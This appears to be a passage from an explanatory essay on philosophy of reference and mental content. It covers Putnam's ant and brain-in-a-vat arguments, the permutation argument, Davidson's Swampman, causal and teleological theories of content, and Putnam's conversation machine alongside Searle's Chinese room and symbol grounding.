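|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ant and Churchill | No | No | No | No |
| The intelligent ant and Churchill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The spilled-paint image and trees | No | No | No | No |
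| Putnam's word "elm" and elms | Yes | A little | Yes, through other speakers | Yes |
| His double's word "elm" and elms | The same, described from the inside | As little as Putnam has | No, only with beeches | No |

We can't tell from the first three cases which factor matters, because each has either all three factors or none. Someone could use the ant just as well to argue that reference requires intention, or that it requires knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has never heard of Genghis Khan and accidentally sneezes his name, but that person also lacks all three. Only the comparison between Putnam and his double on Twin Earth changes the causal connections while keeping everything in the speaker's head the same. Thorpe and Wright base the causal constraint on Twin Earth and don't mention the ant.

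Suppose instead that the ant walks around the raised outline of Churchill's head on a coin and leaves a matching trail of wet sand. The trail is causally connected to Churchill's appearance, but the ant still has no intention or knowledge. Whether the trail depicts him depends on which side is right in the dispute about accidental photographs, but few people would say that the ant had referred to him. Causal contact therefore doesn't seem to be enough for reference.

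To test whether causal contact is *necessary* for reference, we need a case in which someone has an intention and some knowledge but no contact. One possible example is the first baby born in 2200. Putnam's sense of "refer" covers future things, and this baby hasn't affected anybody yet. The causal constraint allows us to refer to the baby only because we can describe it using words like "baby" and "born", which do have suitable causal connections. But we also talk about numbers, which don't seem to cause anything. Thorpe and Wright acknowledge that a simple requirement of causal interaction would exclude far too many of our ordinary concepts.

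The ant therefore gives the causal constraint hardly any support of its own.

Ludwig's doubt about comparing thoughts with marks also applies to the spilled-paint case. He traces the comparison to an old picture of the mind as a theatre. He also points out that Putnam can identify the image in that case only by saying that it is exactly like one of his own images *of a tree*.

A sceptic can agree that a brain in a vat never refers to an actual tree, and still say that it mistakenly thinks "There's a tree in front of me" in our sense of the words. To rule this out, Putnam needs the causal constraint to apply to what people can have in mind as well as to what they can refer to.

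Wright's line 4 also needs a broad sense of "refer", because if there are no brains in vats, nobody refers to any in Putnam's narrow sense. Thorpe and Wright say in a note that "refers" in the proof doesn't imply that such brains exist.

### Would we know what we think?

Brueckner argued in 1986 that if causes outside our heads determine what our words mean, we can't know what we mean until we know what those causes are. Ludwig thinks this doesn't follow. An observer might have to study my surroundings to work out what I mean by "desk", but I don't find out what I am thinking that way. My thoughts could depend on outside causes, and I could still know what I am thinking without investigating those causes.

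Ludwig finds the problem in another of Putnam's assumptions, that a brain in a vat could have exactly the same inner life as ours while its thoughts were about something else. Suppose that when the brain thinks "There's a tree", it is thinking about a feature of the computer program, which Ludwig calls "program feature alpha". Ludwig argues that if I know what I am thinking, I must know it from how the thought seems to me. But on Putnam's assumption, my thought would seem the same whether it was about a tree or about program feature alpha, so I couldn't know which it was about. That would be absurd, and it would also ruin the proof, which relies on my knowing that I can think about vats.

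Putnam could avoid this by rejecting the assumption that thoughts about different things can seem the same. But he would then lose the examples meant to support his account of reference, because they require the same inner item to occur both with and without its usual reference.

Wright's paper suggests a reply. My beliefs about my own thoughts depend on the same surroundings as the thoughts themselves. If my word "tree" refers to trees when I think "There's a tree", it also refers to trees when I think "I believe there's a tree". The word must refer to the same thing in both thoughts, so I'm not wrong about what I believe.

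Thorpe and Wright add that identifying something doesn't require being able to tell it from every possible lookalike. A robbery victim may be able to recognise the robber later, but not pick him out of an identity parade of similar men. In the same way, I may know that I am thinking about a tree even though a thought about program feature alpha would seem no different.

This gives Putnam a way to reject Ludwig's claim that knowing my thoughts depends on how they seem. It works less well over time, as Wright shows with another example. Suppose you fear that someone will secretly move you to a planet that duplicates Earth down to its cities. After ten years there, your word "Edinburgh" would refer to the duplicate city. Before any move, you could argue that you haven't spent the last ten years on that planet, because "Edinburgh" refers to Edinburgh in your language but not in the language of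 people who have. The argument is valid and its premises are true. But the same words would still make a sound argument after you had spent ten years there, because "Edinburgh" and the name of the planet would have changed their reference without your noticing. Knowing today that you will always be able to give the argument is therefore no comfort.

Putnam's scenario avoids this problem because nobody in it ever moves into the vat, so no earlier meaning exists for the brains to lose.

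### The brain removed last night

The same feature limits what the proof can do. If a scientist removed your brain last night and put it in a vat, your words "tree" and "vat" would still refer to trees and vats, because you learned them from people who had seen trees and vats, and one night is too short for the words' reference to change. You could therefore think that you are a brain in a vat, and be right. In one of Wright's versions, the scientist then accidentally destroys himself and the rest of the material universe, which makes most of your beliefs about the present false.

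Thorpe and Wright think we can answer this sceptic without Putnam's argument. If your brain was in your body until yesterday, you still know about last week, including that nobody then was close to being able to keep a human brain in a vat. You can use this knowledge to reject the sceptic's story.

But Thorpe and Wright also describe a case that is harder to rule out. In it, you had a normal childhood and education, and someone put your brain in a vat a few years ago. Your words still refer to the same things because the change was so recent, but the computer has since supplied all your beliefs about what medical technology can do. Putnam's proof doesn't rule out this case, and Thorpe and Wright don't claim to have ruled it out either, but leave their readers to ponder it.

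### A truth we couldn't think

Another objection is that the proof shows that a sentence is false but not what situation we are in. Brueckner compared us with someone who knows that the sentence "Omega is not a regular cardinal" is true but has no idea what it means. A brain in a vat could go through Wright's proof word for word and reach the same last line.

Thorpe and Wright consider this confused when we apply it to ourselves. The brain's argument would be different, because its words mean something else. To worry that I may have proved something other than that I am not a brain in a vat, I must be able to think about brains in vats, which the brain can't do.

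The philosopher Thomas Nagel expressed the worry without mentioning a vat. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that if he accepted Putnam's argument, he would have to say, "Perhaps I can't even think the truth about what I am". Wright similarly argues that the brains can't think that they are brains in a vat, although we can think it about them. There might likewise be some truth about us that we can't think, and that would make our efforts to understand the world look just as pitiful as theirs. Wright concludes that Putnam's proof can't exclude this, because it works only against scenarios we understand.

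According to Thorpe and Wright, Putnam replied to Wright in 1994 that any attempt to say more about this predicament would use notions such as cause, space and fundamental law, which we wouldn't have if we were in it. Thorpe and Wright aren't sure that this works. They can describe the predicament using little more than notions of logic, thinkers, reference and value, as one in which some things are related to us in such a way that we can't refer to them, but would matter enormously to us if we knew of them.

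Thorpe and Wright point out that Putnam's proof shows at most that we *are* not brains in a vat, not that we couldn't have been. This is a more serious problem for Putnam than the recently removed brain, because his main target was metaphysical realism, not scepticism. Metaphysical realists think of the world as independent of our minds, and Putnam took this to imply that even an ideal theory could be false. A realist needs only the possibility that the proof leaves open.

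### Shuffling three objects

Putnam has another argument against metaphysical realism, which doesn't involve vats. It is meant to show that even knowing which of our sentences are true wouldn't determine what our words refer to. He published a version of it in *Realism and Reason* (1977) and returned to it in the second chapter of his 1981 book.

Imagine a world that contains only Churchill, an ant and a shell, and a language with three names and three predicates. The middle column below gives the ordinary interpretation. The other interpretation replaces Churchill with the ant, the ant with the shell, and the shell with Churchill wherever they occur.

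| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Churchill" | Churchill | the ant |
| "Ant" | the ant | the shell |
| "Shell" | the shell | Churchill |
| "smokes" | true of Churchill | true of the ant |
| "crawls" | true of the ant | true of the shell |
| "is bigger than" | Churchill and the ant; Churchill and the shell; the shell and the ant | the ant and the shell; the ant and Churchill; Churchill and the shell |

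"Churchill smokes" is true on both interpretations. On the shuffled one, "Churchill" refers to the ant, and "smokes" is true of the ant. "Shell is bigger than Ant" is also true on both, since the shuffled interpretation pairs Churchill with the shell. "Shell smokes" is false on both.

This always works. Let *p* be the rule for swapping the objects, and let *p*(F) be the set that results from applying *p* to everything in the set F. Then for any object *a*:

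*a* is in F if and only if *p*(*a*) is in *p*(F).

The same holds for pairs of objects. Words like "not", "and" and "something" don't single out particular objects, so every sentence keeps its truth value, however complicated it is.

On the shuffled interpretation, "smokes" doesn't have its usual meaning and is just a word that is true of the ant, so the fact that ants don't smoke is no objection.

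Putnam extends the argument to other possible worlds. He reinterprets "cat" and "mat" so that they apply to cherries and trees in worlds like ours, where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. In other worlds they apply to whatever gives "A cat is on a mat" its usual truth value. The sentence is then true in exactly the same possible worlds as before, although "cat" now applies to cherries in ours. Azzouni says of these arguments that a set of sentences with fixed truth values can do little by itself to determine reference.

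Just as the shape of the ant's line fits Churchill and also someone's uncle or a statue of Churchill, a whole pattern of true sentences fits many different ways of pairing words with things.

Putnam used the idea that "cat" might really refer to cherries as an objection to metaphysical realists. They think of words and mind-independent objects as two separate realms, so they have to explain what pairs them correctly. According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam never accepted such radical indeterminacy himself.

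### Is a causal theory just more theory?

Putnam argues that the obvious answer, a causal theory of reference, only adds more sentences that need interpreting. On that theory, "Churchill" refers to Churchill because he, and not the ant, began the causal chain that led to our use of the name. Putnam replies that we can reinterpret "causes" along with the other words, so that it stands for some other relation, which connects the ant with our use of the name. The sentence "Churchill caused our use of the name 'Churchill'" is then still true, although the name refers to the ant.

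The American philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argued that if a causal theory of reference is right, an interpretation has to fit the actual causal relations, and making our *sentences* about causation come out true isn't enough. If causation constrains reference, it does so whether or not anyone has a theory about it, just as a lock's shape determines which keys fit however we label a diagram of the lock.

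This seems right, and it protects the causal constraint from the permutation argument. But it doesn't show that the constraint is true, or explain why causation rather than some other relation should matter.

Lewis's own solution relied on a difference between natural and unnatural classes. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Lewis's position a kind of "anti-nominalism", on which classes are real and some are natural while others are arbitrary. Cats form a fairly natural class, but things that are cherries in some possible worlds and cats in others don't. Lewis held that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our theory true and giving our words natural things to refer to. The University of Manchester's *Letter of the Month September 2018* (2018) notes that he credited the idea to Gary Merrill, who had suggested, without endorsing the idea himself,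 that Putnam's opponents should reply this way.

Lewis's main aim was to show that our total theory of the world could be false. If any interpretation that made the theory true were acceptable, the theory could hardly be wrong. As Schwarz explains, the preference for natural meanings is supposed to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true.

Natural classes help more with "cat" than with the names in the three-object world. A man and an ant seem equally natural things to refer to, so something else, such as a causal connection, has to determine which of them "Churchill" names. Lewis's view isn't a magical theory of reference in Putnam's sense, because what speakers do with a word still helps determine what it refers to. Putnam might still suspect that it is one, since it makes some things naturally better candidates for reference than others.

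Putnam's vat proof relies on causal connections, while his permutation argument denies that a causal theory can secure reference. The two arguments can seem to conflict, but they are consistent if causal contact is only a necessary condition for reference, as Wright's version assumes. Ludwig notes that Putnam presented the first chapter as a problem for metaphysical realists, and later in the same book abandoned the position he had taken there for "internal realism". On this view, asking what objects the world contains makes sense only within some theory or description, so there is no external standpoint from which to ask whether our words match the world's objects.

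Putnam still defended the vat argument in his 1994 reply to Wright, but he gave up internal realism in the 1990s. He came to think that people perceive trees and cats directly, and that the puzzle about how words could refer to them had depended on a mistaken view of perception.

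## Swampman, a thinker produced by accident

The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined someone who stands among trees but has no past, unlike Putnam's brains in a vat, which have a long past but no contact with trees. The story appears in his 1987 paper "Knowing One's Own Mind", reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001).

Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. It greets his friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy.

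Davidson insists that he and Swampman differ. Swampman can't recognise anybody, "since it never cognized anything in the first place". He can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds, or have any thoughts. He compares thoughts to sunburn. Two patches of skin may be indistinguishable, but only the one that the sun burned is sunburnt, even though sunburn is a condition of the skin alone.

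Swampman resembles the ant's line in some ways but not in others.

| | The ant's line | Swampman |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An ant's wandering | Lightning striking a dead tree |
| What it matches by chance | A caricature of Churchill, in outline | Davidson, in every physical detail |
| Would it be the same if Churchill, or Davidson, had never lived? | Yes | Yes |
| What it can do | Nothing | Walk, answer questions, tell a friend from a stranger |
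| Who finds it meaningful | Passers-by who know Churchill's face | Everyone who talks to him and, it seems, Swampman himself |

The last two rows show why Swampman is much harder to dismiss than the ant's line. Unlike Putnam's hypnotised man, he can also explain his words when someone interrupts him. If having a concept is being able to use signs appropriately, as Putnam held, Swampman seems to have the concept of a tree immediately, without the history that normally comes with such an ability. But under the causal constraint, he can't refer to Davidson's friends, whom he has never met.

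Philosophers have therefore used Swampman to test theories of what makes a state represent something. The relevant theories explain representation without appealing to anyone's thoughts, intentions or interpretations. If one of them is right, Putnam's regress ends.

### Causes and mistakes

In 1977, Dennis Stampe argued that representation depends on causes, much as what a photograph shows depends on what was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* treats his paper as the start of the modern discussion.

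On the simplest causal account, a state is about whatever causes it. Let COW be the brain state, perhaps a pattern of firing neurons, that occurs when a farmer thinks about cows. On this account, COW is about cows because cows cause it.

The simple account runs into trouble when the farmer sees a horse on a dark night and takes it for a cow. Because the horse has caused COW, the account implies that COW is about cows *or* horses on dark nights, and that the farmer has made no mistake. The same reasoning would turn every error into a truth. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the **disjunction problem**, because any further cause can be added to a state's content with another "or". COW can also have other unwanted causes, such as a drug, an electrode, the light on the farmer's retina, or the question "Which animal gives us milk?"

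One repair is to count only what causes COW under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the horse, but not the question or the light on the retina. Fodor also asked why good conditions should determine what COW is about in bad ones, since someone could say that it is about cows by day and cows or horses by night.

The simple account at least implies that the ant's line isn't about Churchill. An ant's walk caused the line, so if the line is about anything, it is about that walk. Whether Swampman can think about cows depends on which causes count. No cow has ever affected him, so he can't yet think about cows if only actual causes matter, but he can if it matters what *would* cause COW in him.

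### Information and learning

Fred Dretske used learning to explain how a thought can be mistaken. On his account, a mental state is about cows if it has acquired, through learning, the function of carrying information about cows. A child practises identifying real cows in daylight, with a teacher correcting her, until her mental state COW reliably indicates that a cow is there. If a horse later triggers COW at night, she is wrong because the state is not performing the function it acquired through learning.

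Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that if the horse had turned up on the last night of training, it would have triggered COW then too, so the lessons fit "cow or horse on a dark night" just as well as "cow". Replying that the teacher meant to teach the child about cows would explain the child's thought by the teacher's intention, which is the kind of explanation the theory was supposed to avoid.

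The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an example Dretske himself used to raise a related difficulty. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held near them makes them swim up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have indicated the wrong direction, but if it is to indicate magnetic north, they have worked perfectly. Dretske concluded that a state definitely represents the more distant thing, in this case low oxygen, only in a creature that can learn new ways of detecting it.

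The ant's line carries no information about Churchill and has acquired no function through learning. Swampman hasn't learned anything either, so Dretske's account implies that he starts without thoughts, though he could acquire them.

### Causes that depend on other causes

Fodor's own theory requires no training. A state is about cows if it is a law that cows cause it, and if other things cause it only because cows do, while cows don't cause it because those other things do. He called this **asymmetric dependence**.

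If cows could no longer trigger COW in the farmer, a horse on a dark night wouldn't trigger it either, because the horse does so only by being mistaken for a cow. If the farmer bought a torch, horses would no longer trigger COW at night, but cows still would. The link with horses depends on the link with cows, but not the other way round, so COW is about cows, and the farmer was wrong when a horse triggered it.

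Fodor added that the dependence must hold at a single time, to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did earlier, but nobody thinks the saliva is about food.

Critics reply that some causes of COW don't depend on cows in the way Fodor requires. An electrode in the right place could trigger COW even if cows couldn't, so hardly any brain state would meet his condition. They also find it odd that horses could cause COW, a chemical event in the brain, only because cows can. The natural explanation is that COW means cow and the farmer mistakes horses for cows, but then the dependence comes from the meaning it was supposed to explain.

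Fodor intended his theory for symbols in the mind. If we apply it to the ant's line in the sand, the line does not represent Churchill, because the ant would have made it whether or not Churchill had ever caused anyone to draw such a shape.

In a passage that Jackman quotes in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, Fodor holds that Swampman can think that it is Wednesday and that water is wet, because "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". Although water has never caused Swampman to say "water", it would do so in situations much like his actual one. But Jackman points out that someone from Twin Earth who suddenly arrived here would have the same dispositions as Davidson, so Fodor's reasoning suggests that both would mean the same by "water", which Putnam denied.

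### What a signal is for

The heart's function is to pump blood, although nobody designed it to. **Teleosemantics** is the family of theories that explain representation by biological function. Most of its defenders hold that a part's function is what natural selection favoured it for. Because this depends on the past, a part can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that is supposed to secrete melatonin but can't. Teleosemantics treats misrepresentation as a similar kind of failure.

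On Ruth Millikan's account, a signal is about whatever must be true if the creatures or organs that use it are to perform their function the way their ancestors did.

Her best-known example is the waggle dance of the honey bee. A bee that has found nectar runs in a line, waggling. The direction and length of the run vary with the direction and distance of the nectar, and other bees fly off accordingly. Past dances helped bees find food when there was nectar at the place that corresponded to the run, so a dance represents that there is nectar at that place. If the nectar has gone by the time the others arrive, the dance was wrong.

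Other animal signals work the same way. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. The slap represents danger at that time and place, because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and leopards, and they respond differently to each.

None of this requires a bee or a beaver to intend its signal to stand for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some recent theories of animal communication allow for representations in the animals' brains but don't use them to explain what the signals mean. So these signals may be counterexamples to the idea that a public mark can represent something only if it gets its meaning from a thought.

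The line in the sand has no such function. Ants' legs evolved to move ants around, not to mark sand, and no creature's survival has depended on such tracks matching Churchill. A draught could also happen to push a dead bee along the path of a dance, but the movement wouldn't come from anything that evolved to send bees to nectar.

The Australian philosopher Karen Neander agreed that functions determine content, but she focused on the system that produces a state rather than the system that uses it. On her account, a sensory state represents whatever the producing system was selected to respond to with that state. Her theory and Millikan's differ about frogs, which flick out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. Frogs benefited from catching these things only when they were edible, so for Millikan the frog's state represents food. But a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so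 Neander held that the state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a moving, inedible pellet has made a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. Neander's account still allows for other mistakes, such as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

Paul Pietroski invented the kimu as an objection to Millikan's theory. These colour-blind creatures acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red. They enjoy the sensation, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan has to say that the new state represents the absence of snorf, since avoiding snorf is what helped the kimu survive. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. Neander could say more plausibly that the state represents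 red.

Both theories imply that the newly formed Swampman represents nothing. Natural selection played no part in producing him, so nothing in his head has a function, however well it works.

### Does Swampman think?

Davidson and Millikan agree that Swampman has no thoughts at first, but for different reasons. Davidson's reason is that Swampman has no personal past. He says in a footnote that an accidental creature could think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right causal history. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, puts more weight on Swampman's lack of ancestors, and quotes a similar case she had published in 1984. She says that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Waiting doesn't obviously give his brain a function, because the mechanisms by which he would learn have no function either.

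Many philosophers regard these conclusions as a refutation. Fodor called them "serious embarrassments" for theories that rely on causal history. Jackman adds that we would find it very hard to excuse Swampman's behaviour on the ground that he can't think. If he punched one of Davidson's friends, we would blame him.

Another objection concerns consciousness. If someone's experience depends only on the present state of their brain, Swampman has the same experience as Davidson. When he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, so his experience appears to be about something. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the brain's present state. Neander and Papineau suggested that Swampman could be conscious without his experience being about anything, a view that defenders of phenomenal intentionality would find incoherent.

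Some philosophers define biological functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay holds roughly that a part has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this theory, Swampman's eyes have a function even though he has no evolutionary history, because they would help him survive as much as anyone's.

Defenders of historical theories usually say that Swampman can't refute these theories, because they concern the nature of a real kind and not our everyday idea of thinking. Millikan defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about many of them by studying a few. Dissecting one frog tells us about other frogs because frogs' genes are copies of earlier genes, and selection weeds out most harmful changes. Davidson belongs to the human kind for this sort of reason. He and Swampman also belong to a kind whose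 members share an exact physical structure, but that doesn't make Swampman a member of the human kind. Millikan thinks that any science covering both Swampman and us would also cover all other physical objects, and that psychology is a science of creatures with our history.

In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) says that Swampman only looks like a thinker, just as Putnam's XYZ only looks like water. Papineau accepts that the comparison works only because Swampman is imaginary. If many such creatures existed, scientists wouldn't have found a history of selection behind every case of representation.

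The comparison shows only that our judgement about Swampman could be wrong. As Peter Schulte has argued, being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, whereas being the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth doesn't, although both descriptions pick out the same stuff. The immediate explanation of Swampman's behaviour, like that of Davidson's, is the present structure of his brain and doesn't involve selection. Papineau denies that the nature of a kind must be internal to its members. Millikan's account of frogs supports him to some extent, since history explains why there are so many similar frogs, even if it isn't needed to explain how one frog catches a fly. But Papineau also allows that a non-historical notion of function can be productive for studying representation. If so, Swampman's lack of ancestors matters to how we classify him, but perhaps not to how his mind works.

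Millikan has another argument that doesn't rely on kinds. Fodor and others think that Swampman's dispositions are enough to determine what his thoughts are about. Millikan asks which dispositions count. Swampman would respond to Davidson's wife, but not if she wore a good enough disguise. He would also respond to a perfect lookalike from Australia, and he might take a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland for a real one. We want to exclude these situations as abnormal, but what is normal depends on what we compare him with. Bright light, for example, isn't normal for a fish that lives three miles down. Swampman has no species or earlier life to compare him with, so in her view nothing makes one of his reactions a recognition and another a mistake. This is a real problem for Fodor, who needs to say which possible situations are relevant without assuming what Swampman is thinking about.

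Jackman proposes a compromise based on how we interpret people. We work out what someone means partly from what they go on to say, though we normally give their past use of a word more weight than their dispositions. A visitor from Twin Earth has a past that ties "water" to XYZ, but Swampman has no past use to weigh against his future use, and he will soon be applying "water" to water. Jackman concludes that we can say Swampman means water from the start, without waiting for the history that Davidson requires.

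The intuition that Swampman can think about things is stronger for general features than for particular people and places. Papineau says that a swamp duplicate of himself might well be unable to represent his wife Rose or Nelson's Column, but that it would seem odd to deny that it could represent the wetness of the water it was standing in. Jackman similarly thinks that even a Swampman on an uninhabited planet could think about houses and toasters, though not about Memphis. Churchill is a particular person, so someone can be inclined to credit Swampman with some thoughts and still agree with Putnam about the ant.

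### Stopping the regress

If any of these theories is right, causes, laws or functions that are not themselves about anything can make an intention to depict Churchill be about him. That would stop Putnam's regress without appealing to another intention or a magical connection.

This also makes better sense of Putnam's intelligent ant, which had seen Churchill and meant to draw him. On a causal theory, the ant can have a purpose that concerns Churchill only if it has seen him or has some other suitable link with him.

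A bee's dance has no intention behind it, but if Millikan is right it still represents nectar, so the lack of an intention can't explain why the ant's line doesn't represent Churchill. On all these theories, the line doesn't represent him because it lacks a suitable connection with him through causes, laws or functions. An intention would be only one way to supply such a connection.

All this depends on the theories being right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers haven't agreed on any way to separate the causes that determine content from the rest without appealing to meaning again. The theories also work best for simple signals and perceptions. A thought about tomorrow isn't caused by tomorrow, for example, so Neander's account of the frog can't be extended directly to such thoughts.

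Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further, arguing that teleosemantics explains only a poorer kind of relation to the world, not real mental content. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2022) reply that this objection relies on two separate requirements for content. The first is that a state can be true or false. The second is **intensionality**, meaning that it matters how a thing is represented, as when someone believes that Churchill smoked but not that the author of *The Second World War* did. A bee's dance seems to meet the first requirement, since there may be no nectar where it sends the other bees, but it is much less clear that it meets the second.

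## Putnam's conversation machine

Swampman has no history, but he can talk, look around and pick things up. In the chapter that begins with the ant, Putnam describes a machine that can only talk. He uses it to ask whether holding a perfect conversation is enough to make a speaker's words refer to things.

### A Turing test for reference

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, without seeing either. Turing thought that if judges can't reliably tell which is which, we should stop doubting that the machine can think.

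Putnam adapts this test to check whether a stranger's words refer to the same things as yours. Suppose you exchange messages with the stranger about apples, cows and the weather. If the conversation goes as smoothly as one with someone you know is speaking ordinary English about ordinary things, the stranger passes what Putnam calls the **Turing Test for Reference**.

Putnam thought this was an excellent test in practice, but he denied that passing it proves shared reference. He thought it possible, though highly improbable, that something could pass and refer to nothing. Machines that do well in typed conversation now exist. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a human character, participants judged it to be the human 73%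 of the time.

Putnam's example is a machine that gives excellent replies in English to whatever anyone types. Its only connection with the outside world is an electric typewriter. It has no cameras, microphones or limbs, and its program couldn't use them if someone plugged them in. It can produce beautiful prose about the scenery of New England, but Putnam finds it evident that we shouldn't say the machine refers to apples, or to anything else.

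The example goes further than the typing monkeys, who hit keys at random, because the machine follows rules that always produce a suitable sentence. Putnam concludes that even a complete program for using words doesn't give them a definite reference if the program deals only with words.

### What the machine lacks

Some of Putnam's reasons are stronger than others. His first is that the machine couldn't recognise an apple, a cow or a steeple if one were in front of it. This alone can't stop its word "apple" from referring to apples, since Putnam can't recognise an elm and still refers to elms. But he can recognise many other things, including the people he could ask about elms, whereas the machine can recognise only typed words.

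If you ask the machine how many words your last message contained and it counts them correctly, it has responded to the message itself. The causal constraint doesn't stop its phrase "your last message" from referring to that message. Putnam therefore goes too far in saying that the machine doesn't refer at all, though this example doesn't show that it can refer to apples.

His next reason is that people connect words with the rest of their lives, and the machine does not. **Language entry rules** take us from experiences of apples to remarks like "I see an apple". **Language exit rules** take us from decisions that we express in words, such as "I am going to buy some apples", to actions other than speaking. In the 1950s, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had drawn a similar distinction between moves into or out of language and moves within it, such as drawing a conclusion. Putnam's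 machine makes only moves within language. He calls its conversation "syntactic play" and says it resembles intelligent talk only as the ant's curve resembles a caricature. The machine seems to us to be talking about apples because *we* use those words for apples.

Putnam doesn't say whether a speaker needs both kinds of rule. Someone with locked-in syndrome may see and hear normally but be able to move only their eyes, and they can still refer to apples. Putnam could reply that they used to pick apples up, or would if their muscles worked. The machine has no such past, and its program contains nothing that would let it control a body.

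He also imagines connecting two of these machines. They would go on "fooling" each other for ever, he writes, even if the rest of the world disappeared. But two people in a sealed bunker could also talk about apples for years after the last apple outside had rotted, and they would still be referring to apples. Unlike the machines, they have eaten apples and would know one if they saw it. The example of the connected machines illustrates isolation vividly, but it adds little to what Putnam has already said about recognition and rules.

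### The link through the designers

The ant would have drawn the same line if Churchill had never lived. Putnam admits he can't say quite the same of the machine, because its programmers presumably wouldn't have written that program in a world without apples. They had seen apples, and their experience and knowledge causally connect real apples to what the machine types.

This is a large concession, because the causal constraint requires only a *suitable* connection, and the ant had none. In this respect the machine is more like a photograph than like the ant's line.

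Putnam replies that the connection is too weak. One of his reasons is that, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, the same machine could have existed in a world without apples. It could have, but lightning could also produce a duplicate of any English speaker, as in Davidson's thought experiment, and it doesn't follow that ordinary English speakers can't refer to apples. The coincidence shows at most that a program doesn't refer by itself. The machine in Putnam's example has an actual history that includes apples.

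He gives more weight to the fact that the machine is "utterly insensitive to the continued existence of apples". If every apple vanished tonight, the machine would talk about apples tomorrow exactly as it did today.

### The dead historian's book

Suppose a historian publishes a book about English cider orchards and dies the next day. If a blight then killed every apple tree, the book would not change. The book is as insensitive to apples as Putnam's machine is, yet its sentences refer to apples.

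Putnam can reasonably answer that the historian referred to apples when she wrote the book, and that the book preserves her words without itself referring to anything. He says his machine refers no more than a record player does. But when a record player plays one of Churchill's speeches, the words still refer to things, because Churchill used them to refer.

So the machine's words might refer to apples even if the machine doesn't. If the designers had written every reply in advance, the replies would refer the way the historian's sentences do. This is harder to say about a machine that composes new replies, because nobody has ever meant anything by those sentences.

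Talk about the distant past causes more trouble for Putnam, because here people are the ones whose talk is insensitive to whether its subject still exists. The last trilobites died about 250 million years ago, so nothing palaeontologists say about them can depend on whether trilobites still exist, yet Putnam's own definition allows reference to past things. Astronomers could also go on discussing a distant star for centuries after it had exploded, until the light of the explosion arrived.

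A better requirement would be that speakers respond to evidence. A palaeontologist who found a trilobite in much younger rock would change her mind about when trilobites died out. The machine can respond to one kind of evidence, the reports people type into it. If you type that a blight has killed all the apple trees, a machine that converses perfectly will start discussing apples in the past tense. It might accept a false report just as readily, but so might a person who gets all their news by post.

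The hermit, however, can go outside and look, while the machine can check what people type only against other things people have typed. Insensitivity to whether apples still exist therefore counts against reference only when it is a symptom of having no entry rules.

### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

John Searle published a similar thought experiment a year before Putnam's book, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to put together answers as good as a native speaker's. Since he is carrying out a program and doesn't understand a word, Searle concludes that no program is enough for understanding.

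The best-known reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can insist that something in him would understand it without his knowing, but they need an argument for this beyond the quality of the answers.

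Another reply is to put the program in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle thought this would only bring more symbols into the room. Some of the characters he received would come from the camera, and some of those he passed out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know it. Here he and Putnam differ. The robot has the kind of links with the world that Putnam's machine lacks, but Searle thought these links make no difference to whether anyone understands.

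In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compares a computer with someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters that the learner can't read. Harnad proposes connecting some basic words with the ability to sort things by how they look, sound or feel. A system that could already pick out horses and stripes could learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise the first zebra it saw.

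This explains how a small number of entry rules could support a large vocabulary. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi objected in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) that such proposals implicitly rely on meanings supplied from outside, for instance by a trainer who decides which sortings are correct. That objection may be too strict, since children also learn words from adults who correct them. Putnam would worry more that a system might sort its signals perfectly even if they didn't come from horses, as with the brains in a vat.

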